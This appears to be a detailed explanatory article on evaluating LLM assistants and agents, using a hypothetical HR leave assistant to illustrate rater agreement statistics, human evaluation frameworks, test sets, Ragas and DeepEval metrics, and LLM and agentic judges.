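In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell two systems apart. Using datasets in which many people had rated the same items, they simulated one system that matched the human raters and another with some of its responses randomly altered. In one dataset, 123 people had each judged the safety of 350 conversations. With 30% of the responses altered, some metrics needed 1,000 ratings, and did best when 100 people rated each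 of ten conversations. A metric that counted only the most common answer for each conversation needed 5,000 ratings.

QUEST's clinical minimum yields 780 ratings per dimension (130 outputs times six raters). The simulation shows that the right number depends on the task and the metric, but it doesn't prove that 780 is too few, because it compared two systems on a question that divides people. Pandita and colleagues also found that researchers overstate their certainty if they ignore that the same people rate many items. A strict rater rates every item strictly, so 780 ratings from six people contain less information than 780 from 780 people.

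### Measuring agreement

Suppose two HR officers each read the same 100 replies and pass or fail them for correctness.

| | Officer B passes | Officer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Officer A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies. That sounds good, but two officers who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, then

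$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To estimate $p_e$, the team multiplies the officers' pass rates, does the same with their fail rates, and adds the results:

$$p_e = 0.88 \times 0.87 + 0.12 \times 0.13 \approx 0.78, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.31.$$

(The final figure uses the unrounded value of $p_e$, 0.7812.)

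The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one officer failed 20 of the replies, but both failed only five, so a list of bad replies to fix would depend heavily on which officer drew it up. Kappa does not show which officer was right about the other 15, or whether either was careless. A high kappa wouldn't show that the officers were right either, because two officers who relied on last year's handbook could agree perfectly on the wrong number of days.

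Kappa also depends on how many replies are bad. Suppose a much worse assistant had 43 replies that both officers pass, 42 that both fail, and 15 on which they disagree (8 one way and 7 the other). They still agree on 85%, but kappa is now 0.70, which meets QUEST's example of consensus. Kappa may therefore fall when a team improves its assistant, even though its raters disagree no more often than before.

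In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, reviewers checking the grading criteria agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero because they raised hardly any objections. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar effect in a small example using Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works for any number of raters. Changing one of the 18 ratings lowered alpha from 0.70 to 0.24, while percentage agreement fell only from 94% to 89%.

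Statisticians have proposed several alternatives. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares some of them and recommends the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. The main alternatives give the following results for the first pair of officers.

| Statistic | How it treats the ratings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Makes no correction for chance | 0.85 |
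| Cohen's kappa | Estimates chance from each rater's own pass and fail rates | 0.31 |
| PABAK | Sets chance agreement at one half | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Estimates chance in a way that high pass rates affect less | 0.81 |
| B-statistic | Compares squared agreements with the products of the raters' totals | 0.82 |
| Agreement on passes | Looks only at how well the raters' passes match | 0.91 |
| Agreement on fails | Looks only at how well the raters' fails match | 0.40 |

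The officers could therefore meet or miss a threshold of 0.7 depending on the statistic. The last two rows are the most useful for the leave assistant's team because they show that the officers' difficulty is in recognizing bad replies.

Researchers also interpret the same kappa value differently. In a guide to kappa for health researchers, McHugh reports that the traditional labels are "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. McHugh considers these labels too generous for health care and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. But McHugh also notes that the chance correction assumes raters guess on every item, which trained raters don't do, and recommends calculating both kappa and percentage agreement. Evaluators should also include the table of passes and fails, which takes up three lines and lets readers calculate any of the other figures.

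Cohen designed kappa for two raters, but QUEST calls for four or six. Tam and colleagues recommend using several statistical tests and mention others that suit larger groups, so a team can easily correct this mismatch. For example, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters, and also averaged a form of Cohen's kappa over every pair of raters. It repeated some questions to check each rater's consistency. Agreement was highest on completeness and lowest on whether answers kept to the system's scope, so a single figure for the whole evaluation would have hidden this difference.

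### Rating again after discussion

QUEST's cycle of discussion and re-rating can clarify vague guidelines. The two HR officers might find that one of them fails every reply that leaves out the March 31 deadline, while the other fails only replies that give a wrong date. The team can then write a rule for replies that omit the deadline.

But if the officers rate the same replies again, they will partly be remembering the discussion. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, says that Cohen's kappa assumes independent raters. In the note-summary case, the two residents on the panel are still in training and may not want to contradict the senior physician twice. A team that repeats the rating until kappa passes 0.7 may also reach that threshold because of chance or rater fatigue.

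A better method is to discuss one batch, revise the guidelines, and then have the raters judge a new batch separately. The note-summary case comes close with its trial of ten summaries, although it doesn't specify that the team measures agreement again afterwards. Teams can also report agreement from before the discussion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, reports the agreement between its two annotators before they settled on shared answers.

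Raters will still disagree on some cases however many times the criteria are revised. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether chatbot answers to medical questions met specific written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest came from the particular case or from inconsistency within a physician's own judgments.

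The physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time. The median number of physicians grading a case was two. If every case had been graded by two, these figures would imply a kappa of about 0.36. QUEST gives 0.7 as an example of consensus, which is roughly twice as high, so a hospital could only reach it on questions like these by persuading physicians to change their judgments.

Borgohain and Mariathas did find one cause of disagreement that evaluators can address. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Fixing these problems would bring only a modest improvement, because they explained only about 3% of the variation. Showing the leave assistant's raters whether the employee works part-time would still be worthwhile.

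The scoring phase can also hide a disagreement. Suppose six officers rate a reply for accuracy. Five give it 5 out of 5, but the sixth gives it 1 because the company moved the deadline last week, which only that officer knows. The median is 5 and the mean is 4.3, so the reply looks good on either measure. The team would learn more by asking the sixth officer to explain the low score.

### Blinding, fluent writing and rating scales

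Raters who know that a machine wrote a reply may judge it more harshly, or more kindly if they helped to build the machine. Blinding prevents this by hiding the source. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinded ratings, 20 reported unblinded ones, and 80 did not mention blinding. The paper does not account for the remaining study. Some of the 80 may have used blinding without reporting it, and others may have had only one source to rate, which would make blinding less useful. Even so, readers of most of these studies cannot tell whether the raters' expectations affected the results.

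Blinding raters is easy when there is something to compare the system's output with. The leave assistant's team could shuffle the assistant's replies together with ones that HR staff wrote and remove the names. The team would also have to remove other clues to who wrote each reply, such as a standard greeting.

ConSiDERS, the framework by Elangovan and colleagues at Amazon, focuses on errors of this kind. Its name stands for six "pillars": consistency, scoring criteria, differentiating, user experience, responsible and scalability. A checklist turns these pillars into questions for the evaluator. Did the raters pass a qualifying exam? How many test cases covered each criterion, and could the model have seen them in training? Did the order of the outputs reveal which model wrote them? What was the raters' background? Which parts of the evaluation were automated?

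Elangovan and colleagues mainly argue that people mistake fluent writing for true writing. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe statements that are easy to take in. Since language models write fluently, a rater who scores the accuracy of a whole reply from 1 to 5 may really be scoring its style. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check each fact separately, much as in the count of supported claims described earlier. This method doesn't work for qualities such as coherence, which belong to the whole text.

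Raters' scores are also unstable. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they re-rated an item soon afterwards. Ratings in the middle of a scale tend to change more than those at the ends, so a 3 for accuracy is less dependable than a 1.

This advice conflicts with QUEST. Tam and colleagues list the Likert scale, on which people typically choose one of five or seven steps, as a way to measure almost every dimension, including accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues would keep it for impressions such as readability. They judged that nine of the 19 medical journal papers they looked at, all of which used such scales to assess ChatGPT, had used them for factual correctness or completeness. ConSiDERS has the better case here, because whether a summary gives the right dose is a matter of fact that a rater can check against the notes.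 QUEST also offers comparison with expert-prepared answers as a way to measure accuracy, and its triage case uses this for the triage decisions.

The evidence behind ConSiDERS is mostly indirect. It comes from a position paper that draws on psychology, research on user experience and earlier reviews of human evaluation. Much of the psychology predates language models. Elangovan and colleagues chose the 19 papers by hand, and the sample is small. They did not test whether teams that follow the checklist reach better conclusions than teams that don't. They expect that adapting it to a particular product may take trial and error.

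### SPHERE's evaluation card

QUEST and ConSiDERS are mainly about judging outputs, but a team may also want to know what happens when people use the system. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a one-page card for describing a study of any system that people work with through an interface. The card has five questions, which divide into 18 options. The table shows how the leave assistant's team might fill it in.

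| Question | Options on the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What are we evaluating? | The model or the whole system; its effectiveness, its efficiency or users' satisfaction | The whole assistant; whether employees book leave correctly |
| How? | Intrinsic (the output itself) or extrinsic (its effects in use); with numbers or through descriptions | Extrinsic; count booking errors, then interview ten employees |
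| Who takes part? | Experts or users; fixed automatic checks or an LLM judge | Forty employees, with two HR officers to check the bookings |
| When, and for how long? | Seconds; minutes or hours; days or longer | January to April, to include the March 31 deadline |
| How do we check the evaluation? | Reliability; validity | Both officers check the same bookings separately; compare with employees who use only the handbook |

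The SPHERE card makes some choices hard to overlook. A team that writes "ten minutes" under duration can see that the evaluation is too short to show whether employees come to trust the assistant too much. But unlike QUEST, SPHERE sets no minimum, so a team can fill in the whole card for a very poor evaluation, such as one with two colleagues, ten minutes and no checks.

Nine researchers built the SPHERE card from their own experience, listing what they thought mattered and grouping the items into themes. They then used it to review 39 papers on systems built with language models. Only two of the papers had tested a system in people's everyday lives, and only five had more than 30 participants. The review shows that the card can reveal gaps in published work, at least when its designers use it.

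The evidence that the card helps other people consists of two very small case studies. In one, researchers behind two of the reviewed papers thought about how to improve their own evaluations, filled in a card and thought again. Both then suggested a long-term study. In the other, two doctoral students planned how to reproduce an evaluation from a paper, then revised their plans after seeing the card for it. The revised plans were more detailed and accurate. One student had missed an automatic evaluation and a case study the first time. But everybody used the card on their second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Ma and colleagues call for more thorough tests, and warn that busy researchers might fill in the card just for show.

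### Ratings from users

Employees can report what HR officers cannot see, such as whether they understood a reply and what they did next. They also ask questions that the team would not have thought of. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom collected feedback from users, often through star ratings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Six of them doubted that such simple signals were much use. One, who worked on legal research, said that answers in that field can go wrong in specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. An employee who clicks thumbs-down on the leave assistant may have received a rule from the old handbook, a rude reply or a correct answer about a policy they dislike. The developers would need to fix the search in the first case, the wording in the second and nothing in the third. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.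 This helps with problems the team has anticipated, but all other problems are recorded as "something else".

A thumbs-up can also mislead, because employees may be satisfied with a wrong answer. Most users probably never click either button, and those who do may be unusually happy or angry.

Watching people use the system can show developers why users react as they do. In the car sessions described earlier, the technical staff saw a bug where the driver saw a feature, and they found out only because the driver was thinking aloud. A log would have shown a mismatch between the request and the response, and a thumbs-up would have shown that the driver was happy, but neither would have revealed the reason. The driver was also in a good position to judge the response, having seen or heard what the system did. An employee who is delighted with a wrong leave allowance can't tell from the answer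 that it is wrong, so the team shouldn't redefine correctness to fit the employee's reaction.

People may not prefer what works best, even when they can see the results. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they were faster and made fewer mistakes with a single-level one. Many researchers still rely on what users tell them. Among the papers in the SPHERE review, 25 measured a system's effects in use quantitatively, and eight of those reported only users' ratings on a scale.

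Experts can supply some of what users don't know. Fifteen of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked with specialists such as lawyers, often throughout development. One team began by interviewing interior designers, showed them the product in workshops, and later built a platform where the designers scored its accuracy. Experts who work with a team for that long learn the product well, but they also get used to its quirks and may grade against criteria they helped write. The leave assistant's team could keep one HR officer as a regular adviser and ask another, who has never seen the assistant, to check whether employees actually had the leave they booked.

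## Measuring with test sets, automatic scores and LLM judges

Two HR officers could spend several days rating 130 of the leave assistant's replies, but their ratings would apply only to the assistant as it was that week. Its replies may get better or worse whenever the developers edit its instructions or the provider updates the model. The developers can't ask the officers to rate replies again after every change, so they put together a test set, a fixed collection of questions, and have software score the replies.

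Rudd and colleagues organize their guide around three pillars: datasets (the questions, with or without expected answers), metrics (the scores) and methodology (how a team runs the test, including how often it repeats each question). The guide sensibly starts with datasets, since no metric can make up for a test set full of questions that employees never ask.

### Where test cases come from

Once the assistant is in use, its logs show what employees type. Rudd and colleagues warn that privacy rules may limit the use of this data, and that user feedback over-represents bad experiences. A test set made from thumbs-down clicks would make the assistant look worse than it is. Logs also leave out whatever employees don't ask a chatbot. Someone whose parent has just died may phone HR instead, so the logs may contain almost nothing about bereavement leave. Before launch there are no logs, but a team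 can survey future users.

Experts can fill some of these gaps. An HR officer, for example, knows which rules people misread and can write both the question and the correct answer. Rudd and colleagues call a set of such pairs a "golden" dataset and prefer it for tasks that need specialized knowledge, although it is slow and expensive to make. Experts also tend to word their questions in specialist language. The search component will probably handle "What is the carry-over entitlement for part-time staff?" better than "im on 3 days a week do i lose my holiday".

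The cheapest way to get test questions is to have another language model read the handbook and write hundreds of them, with answers. The guide calls this a "silver" dataset. A team can get more variety by telling the model to write as different kinds of people or by raising its temperature, but somebody still has to check the results.

Questions that a model writes from a document are rarely about anything the document omits. In *Ragas* (2023), Es, James and colleagues had ChatGPT write a question for each of 50 Wikipedia pages and told it to ask only what the page's introduction fully answered.

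A team can fill this gap by asking about things that don't exist, as Rudd and colleagues suggest. Their example is a software vulnerability with an official-looking number from the year 2037. The leave assistant's team could ask how to apply for "solar eclipse leave" and count how often the assistant invents a procedure. It should also count the opposite mistake, where the assistant says it doesn't know even though the answer is in the passages. Telling the assistant to admit when it doesn't know can reduce the first mistake but increase the second, so a test set with only one kind of question would show only the benefit or only the harm.

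A team can also use metamorphic testing to get more out of its existing test cases. Racharak and colleagues swap in synonyms, introduce typos, add negations and change details such as a person's gender. A negation can reverse the correct answer, so a team that generates such cases automatically has to make sure the expected answer changes too.

The guide sums up a good dataset in five D's. It has a *defined scope*, is *demonstrative* of real use, is *diverse*, is *decontaminated* (the model did not see the cases in training) and is *dynamic*. Being dynamic matters most for the leave assistant, because a new handbook can make dozens of expected answers wrong at once. Rudd and colleagues also warn that the questions don't represent real use if scores are high but users are unhappy, and that they may be too easy if scores are always high.

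### How many questions and how many runs

The guide offers a rough formula for the number of questions. If $m$ is the score the team expects, $\epsilon$ the margin of error it will accept and $z$ a constant for the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%), then

$$n = \frac{z^2\, m(1-m)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

A team that expects 80% of replies to be correct needs about 246 test questions to measure that rate to within five percentage points, and about 1,537 to measure it to within two. These numbers apply to one overall score. If a tenth of the 246 questions come from part-time staff, the margin of error for that group is about 16 points, so the team could miss that the assistant is often giving them wrong replies.

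Replies vary between runs, so Rudd and colleagues recommend running the whole test ten times or more on the same inputs. If the score varies between 78% and 82% when nothing has changed, a score of 81% after an edit is no evidence of improvement. They add that the variation may depend on the time of day, because a busy system can process requests differently from a quiet one. Ten runs of a 246-question test produce 2,460 replies but don't test any additional questions.

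To compare two versions of the assistant, a team can look at the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose both versions answer the same 200 questions, 15 of which only the old version gets right and 30 of which only the new version gets right. The guide recommends McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results like these. The test uses only those 45 questions and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 15–30 would be if the versions were equally good. Here the probability is about 3%. The test does not show whether a net gain of 15 correct answers is worth having.

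### Comparing replies with a reference answer

Ordinary code can do some of the scoring, such as checking whether the assistant passed a pay dispute to HR or whether a reply contains "March 31". Full sentences are harder to score, and for years researchers did it by counting the words each one shared with a reference answer. The best-known metrics of this kind are ROUGE, for summaries, and BLEU, for translations.

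Scores based on word overlap can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Yes, up to five days, by March 31." The wrong reply "Yes, up to ten days, by March 31" contains seven of its eight words, so a simple overlap score would be 0.88. The correct reply "Five at most, and they lapse after March 31" contains three and would score 0.38. Rudd and colleagues illustrate the problem with a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that puts the astronauts on Mars but shares most of its wording with the reference.

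Two later methods compare meanings. One uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This handles the paraphrase well, but "five days" and "ten days" may also get similar numbers. The other, natural language inference, uses a model to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It should catch the wrong number if the model is good enough.

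Every one of these methods needs a reference answer that somebody has written and kept up to date.

### How Ragas scores a reply

Es and colleagues designed Ragas for developers who have no reference answers. The original version used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to calculate three metrics from the question, the retrieved passages and the reply.

The first is *faithfulness*, which is Ragas's name for groundedness. The model splits the reply into short statements. It then receives the passages and the list of statements, and decides for each whether the passages support it. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the set of supported ones, then

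$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose an employee asks about carrying over leave, and the assistant's reply contains these five claims:

1. Employees can carry over unused leave.
2. The limit for full-time staff is five days.
3. Part-time staff get a share of that in proportion to their hours.
4. The days lapse after March 31.
5. Managers can extend that date.

The passages support the first four, so faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8. All claims count equally, although the fifth could make an employee lose five days of leave. If the assistant had added five harmless facts from the handbook, the score would have risen to 0.9 despite the same mistake. A reply with no factual claims, such as "Please ask HR", has no score because the formula divides zero by zero.

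*Answer relevance* measures whether the reply addresses the question. The model reads only the reply and writes $n$ questions that it might be answering. The software then compares the embedding of each generated question $q_i$ with that of the real question $q$:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i).$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If an employee asks how many days they can carry over and when they must use them by, but the reply gives only the number, the generated questions will be about the number and the score will fall. However, "ten days" leads to the same generated questions as "five days", so a wrong reply can score as high as a right one. Es and colleagues state that the metric ignores factuality.

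*Context relevance* concerns the search. The model copies out the sentences in the passages that help to answer the question, and the score is

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of sentences copied out}}{\text{total number of sentences in the passages}}.$$

If the search returns ten sentences and only two matter, the score is 0.2.

To test the metrics, Es and colleagues used their 50 Wikipedia questions and made a worse alternative for each case. For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered without seeing the page. For answer relevance, it was told to answer incompletely. For context relevance, the researchers added related material to the text. Two people chose the better item in each pair, and Ragas's scores matched their choice 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. Asking ChatGPT directly for a score from 0 to 10 matched less often, at 72%, 52% and 63%.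 Splitting the reply into claims apparently helped a good deal.

The test was easy, however, because one item in each pair was bad by design. Recognizing the worse of two answers doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means four-fifths of the claims are sound. The model is also several generations old, so the percentages no longer describe what a developer would get today.

### What has changed in Ragas since 2023

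Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness* still defines the metric as the fraction of claims that are supported. Developers can now also use a small, free classifier instead of a large model to check the claims.

Answer relevance keeps its formula, with three generated questions by default. In an example from Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, someone asks when the first Super Bowl was and gets the date in one short sentence. The reply scores about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 would fail a perfect reply. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a tool that copies Ragas's core logic, describes another rule that sets the score to 0 if the model flags the reply as noncommittal every time. The leave assistant would therefore score 0 for saying that the handbook doesn't cover a case, even when this is true and what the employee needs to hear.

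Ragas now calculates context relevance in a completely different way. According to its *Nvidia Metrics*, a model rates the passages as a whole twice, from 0 to 2, using a different prompt each time, and the software halves the ratings and averages them. *Nvidia Metrics* says this costs less and avoids errors in dividing text into sentences. If the two ratings for the ten sentences above were 1 and 2, the new score would be 0.75, while the old one was 0.2. A team that compared its scores from before and after the upgrade would mistakenly think its search had greatly improved.

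The library has also added metrics that take account of the order of the passages. If $v_k$ is 1 when the passage in position $k$ is relevant and 0 when it isn't, and $P_k$ is the share of relevant passages among the first $k$, then Ragas' *Context Precision* defines

$$\text{context precision} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\, v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}.$$

If the relevant passages are first and third of three, this is (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. If they are second and third, it falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.58. *Context recall* is the share of the claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages contain. *ragR* (2026), a version of these tools for the R programming language, combines the two with faithfulness and answer relevance, and stores a reference answer with every question. Ragas was first designed to work without reference answers, but a metric can hardly detect a missing passage without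 some record of what the search should have found.

### What DeepEval adds

DeepEval works much like Pytest. A developer can set a threshold for a metric, and the test fails if a reply scores below it. Racharak and colleagues note that DeepEval includes the Ragas metrics, adds others for bias and toxic language, generates synthetic test data and explains its scores. DeepEval also includes G-Eval, in which the developer describes a quality in words and a language model scores replies for it. The leave assistant's team could use G-Eval to score tact in replies about bereavement, which Ragas's original metrics don't cover.

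Two libraries can use the same metric name for different calculations. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a port of DeepEval to the Elixir programming language, describes three verdicts on each claim: the passages support it, contradict it or don't settle it. If the passages never mention whether managers can extend the deadline, the fifth claim in the example is unsettled. If the software counts only contradictions as failures, the reply scores 1.0, whereas Ragas gives it 0.8. A team that cares about invented rules needs to find out how its library treats unsettled claims.

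### LLM judges

Most of these metrics already use an LLM judge for some step, but a developer can also have a judge make the whole assessment. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the reply and a rubric, which is a set of grading instructions. A rubric for correctness might tell the judge to fail any reply that gives a number of days, a date or a condition that differs from the current policy, and to ignore tone and length. The judge also needs the policy itself. Rudd and colleagues advise against taking such background material from the system under test, because a judge given last year's handbook will pass replies that state an outdated rule.

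A judge can grade each reply separately or choose the better of two. Choosing is easier for both models and people, and it suits a team that wants to know whether its new prompt beats the old one. It can't show whether the winning prompt is good enough to launch, since both replies may be wrong. It also hides the size of the difference, because a reply that is better only in its punctuation counts as much as one that corrects a false deadline.

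Rudd and colleagues list known biases of LLM judges toward long replies, lists, certain styles, replies in a particular position, and the judge's own writing. Teams can counter some of these by showing the judge each pair of replies twice, in opposite orders, and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same, or by choosing a judge from a different company than the model being tested. The bias toward long replies is harder to correct, because a longer reply is sometimes better.

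*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of LLM judges is close to that of humans on many open-ended tasks. A closer look at one recent comparison suggests some caution about how well they agree with experts.

Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business built EvalAgent, a program that writes evaluations for other AI systems. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares its evaluations with those of a coding assistant that lacked EvalAgent's special instructions. Three experts and an LLM judge running on Claude Opus 4.5 compared 40 pairs of evaluations on five qualities. The judge picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of the 40 pairs. On the individual qualities, it agreed with them in 150 of 200 judgments, or 75%.

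But the experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons. A judge that always chose EvalAgent would have agreed with them on individual qualities about 80% of the time, more often than the real judge did. The 39 matches are also weaker evidence because one side nearly always won. The judge's agreement with the experts ranged from 97.5% on whether the evaluation used relevant metrics to 50% on the quality of its plan. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low figures to subjectivity, but the experts agreed with one another almost perfectly overall (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.92), so they evidently shared an idea of quality that the judge's choices didn't reflect.

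Results like these don't transfer to the leave assistant. A judge that compares evaluation plans well may still be poor at spotting a wrong deadline, and the only way to find out is to test it on replies about leave.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

To validate a judge, the team has HR officers label a sample of replies as good or bad and compares the judge's verdicts with their labels. The team can use some of the labeled replies to improve the judge's rubric, but it should test the judge on others. Otherwise, it will learn only how well the rubric fits the replies used to improve it.

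Two numbers describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good replies that the judge passes. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad replies that it fails. If $\theta$ is the real share of good replies, the judge passes $\text{TPR} \times \theta$ of all replies correctly and $(1-\text{TNR}) \times (1-\theta)$ by mistake. These add up to the observed pass rate $p$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

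$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of replies, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

In 1,000 replies, about 727 are good, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad replies, for a total of 800 passes. The judge agrees with the officers on about 85% of replies, even though it passes two in every five bad ones.

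The judge's errors also make differences between versions look smaller. If a new version of the assistant has a pass rate of 84% with the same judge, its corrected rate is 80%. The real improvement is about seven points, although the judge's pass rate rose by only four.

The correction is imprecise when few bad replies have been labelled. If the officers found only 20 bad replies and the judge failed 12 of them, the TNR is 0.60, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.79. To narrow this range, the team needs more labelled bad replies, which it may have to search for. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as before. A new model that writes more fluently may get more wrong replies past the judge, so the team should label a fresh sample after a big change. If TPR and TNR add up to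 1, the judge passes good and bad replies at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts.

Real tests can be much worse than the one in this example. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe EvalGen, a tool they built and tried on the outputs of two existing systems. EvalGen proposes criteria and writes several possible tests for each, some in code and some as judge prompts. It then keeps the tests that best match a user's grades.

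| | Medical system | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 84 | 100 |
| Good outputs, according to people | 68% | 51% |
| Good outputs that the tests pass (TPR) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Bad outputs that the tests fail (TNR) | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Pass rate these figures imply | 83% | 44% |

The tests would have made the medical system look far better than it was and the product descriptions somewhat worse. Someone who read only the pass rates would think the medical system was nearly twice as good as the one that wrote product descriptions.

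### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't know what they want before they start to label, although validation assumes they do. They watched nine practitioners think aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants could write their own criteria, ask the tool to suggest some, or grade some outputs first.

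Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had started with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another became unsure what the rule against hashtags meant after seeing that some outputs listed "Nike" instead of "#Nike". Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. People have to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they need for grading.

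Some drift reflects learning, as with the rule about passing on pay disputes. But drift can also lower the standard to match whatever the system does. An officer who fails the first reply that omits the March 31 deadline may start to think the deadline is optional after seeing thirty more like it. The change from "every" to "most" proper nouns could be learning or a lowered standard. A team can tell which it is only by asking whether the product's users would accept the new rule.

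The study was small, and its participants had answered a call for people interested in validating evaluators, so they may have thought harder about their criteria than most. They also worked on a task that was not their own. Practitioners who know their product well might change their criteria less. But in interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, most participants found their constructs by reacting to outputs, which suggests that practitioners also work out what they want as they go.

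Later systems have built this process into the software. EvalAgent reads records of a system's behaviour before writing criteria. You et al. describe judges that compose their own rubrics during an evaluation, some of which search the web for unwritten requirements. This saves effort, and eight of Shankar's nine participants were pleased with the criteria that EvalGen suggested. But a rubric can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. If the March and April scores come from different rubrics, the difference between them means very little. A team that revises its criteria should therefore save the old version, relabel the validation sample and run the new judge on the old replies.

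### Judges that gather evidence

An ordinary judge has access only to what the developer puts in its prompt. In the notation of You and colleagues, its verdict is $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item to judge and $C$ the accompanying material. If the assistant tells an employee "You have eight days left", the judge can't check this without the employee's leave record, whatever the rubric says.

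Some newer judges can run a series of checks before giving a verdict, using each result to choose the next check. In different research systems, they run code, search the web or use a program that verifies mathematical proofs. You et al. call them agentic judges, under a fairly strict definition that excludes asking the same model five times and taking a vote. For the leave assistant, such a judge could open the current handbook and the employee's record, and so catch a reply that is faithful to an outdated passage.

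When You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with ordinary judges on three benchmarks, they found uneven improvement. They point out that these benchmarks mostly ask which reply people prefer, which gives a judge little reason to look anything up. That is a fair defense, but it means that the main advantage of agentic judges is still largely unmeasured. Agentic judges also cost more to run, and one with access to employees' leave records is another system the company has to secure.

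### Agents that act over many steps

Evaluating a product that takes actions also requires evidence. Suppose the company upgrades its assistant to an agent that can book leave. The agent has to ask for the dates, check the employee's balance, look at the team calendar, submit the request and confirm it. It could send a confirmation without having made the booking, so a judge that reads only the final reply can't verify that the booking exists.

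Scoring the outcome means checking the HR system for the right booking. This is usually the most important check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a faulty process can still produce a correct result. The agent may have skipped the balance check, and the employee happened to have enough days. Scoring the path means checking the steps. However, a test that requires one exact sequence will fail an agent that harmlessly looks at the calendar before the balance.

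*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP and Stanford University, takes a middle course by writing the subgoals as short notes in plain language, such as "the agent should turn on the wifi". A judge reads the log of the conversation and the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent met each subgoal. Because judges also vary, the judge repeats this several times and the majority verdict counts. An agent that meets three of four subgoals has a progress score of 0.75.

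They also measure how quickly an agent makes progress. Suppose two agents both meet all four subgoals by the fourth turn, but one meets three in the first turn and the other only one. Progress divided by turns is 0.25 for both, while the area under the progress curve is 2.75 for the first agent and 1.25 for the second. The area is the better measure if early results help with later steps. If the order makes no difference, as in booking a flight and a hotel, dividing progress by turns is better.

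A fixed list of user messages doesn't work in such tests, because the agent may ask a question the list doesn't answer. Chong and colleagues have a language model play the user, once as an expert and once as a novice with the same task. A novice might ask for "a week off in July" without giving dates, and a good agent would ask which week. One weakness of the method is that the judge reads only the log, so if the log records a booking that the HR system later rejected, the judge will mark the subgoal as met.

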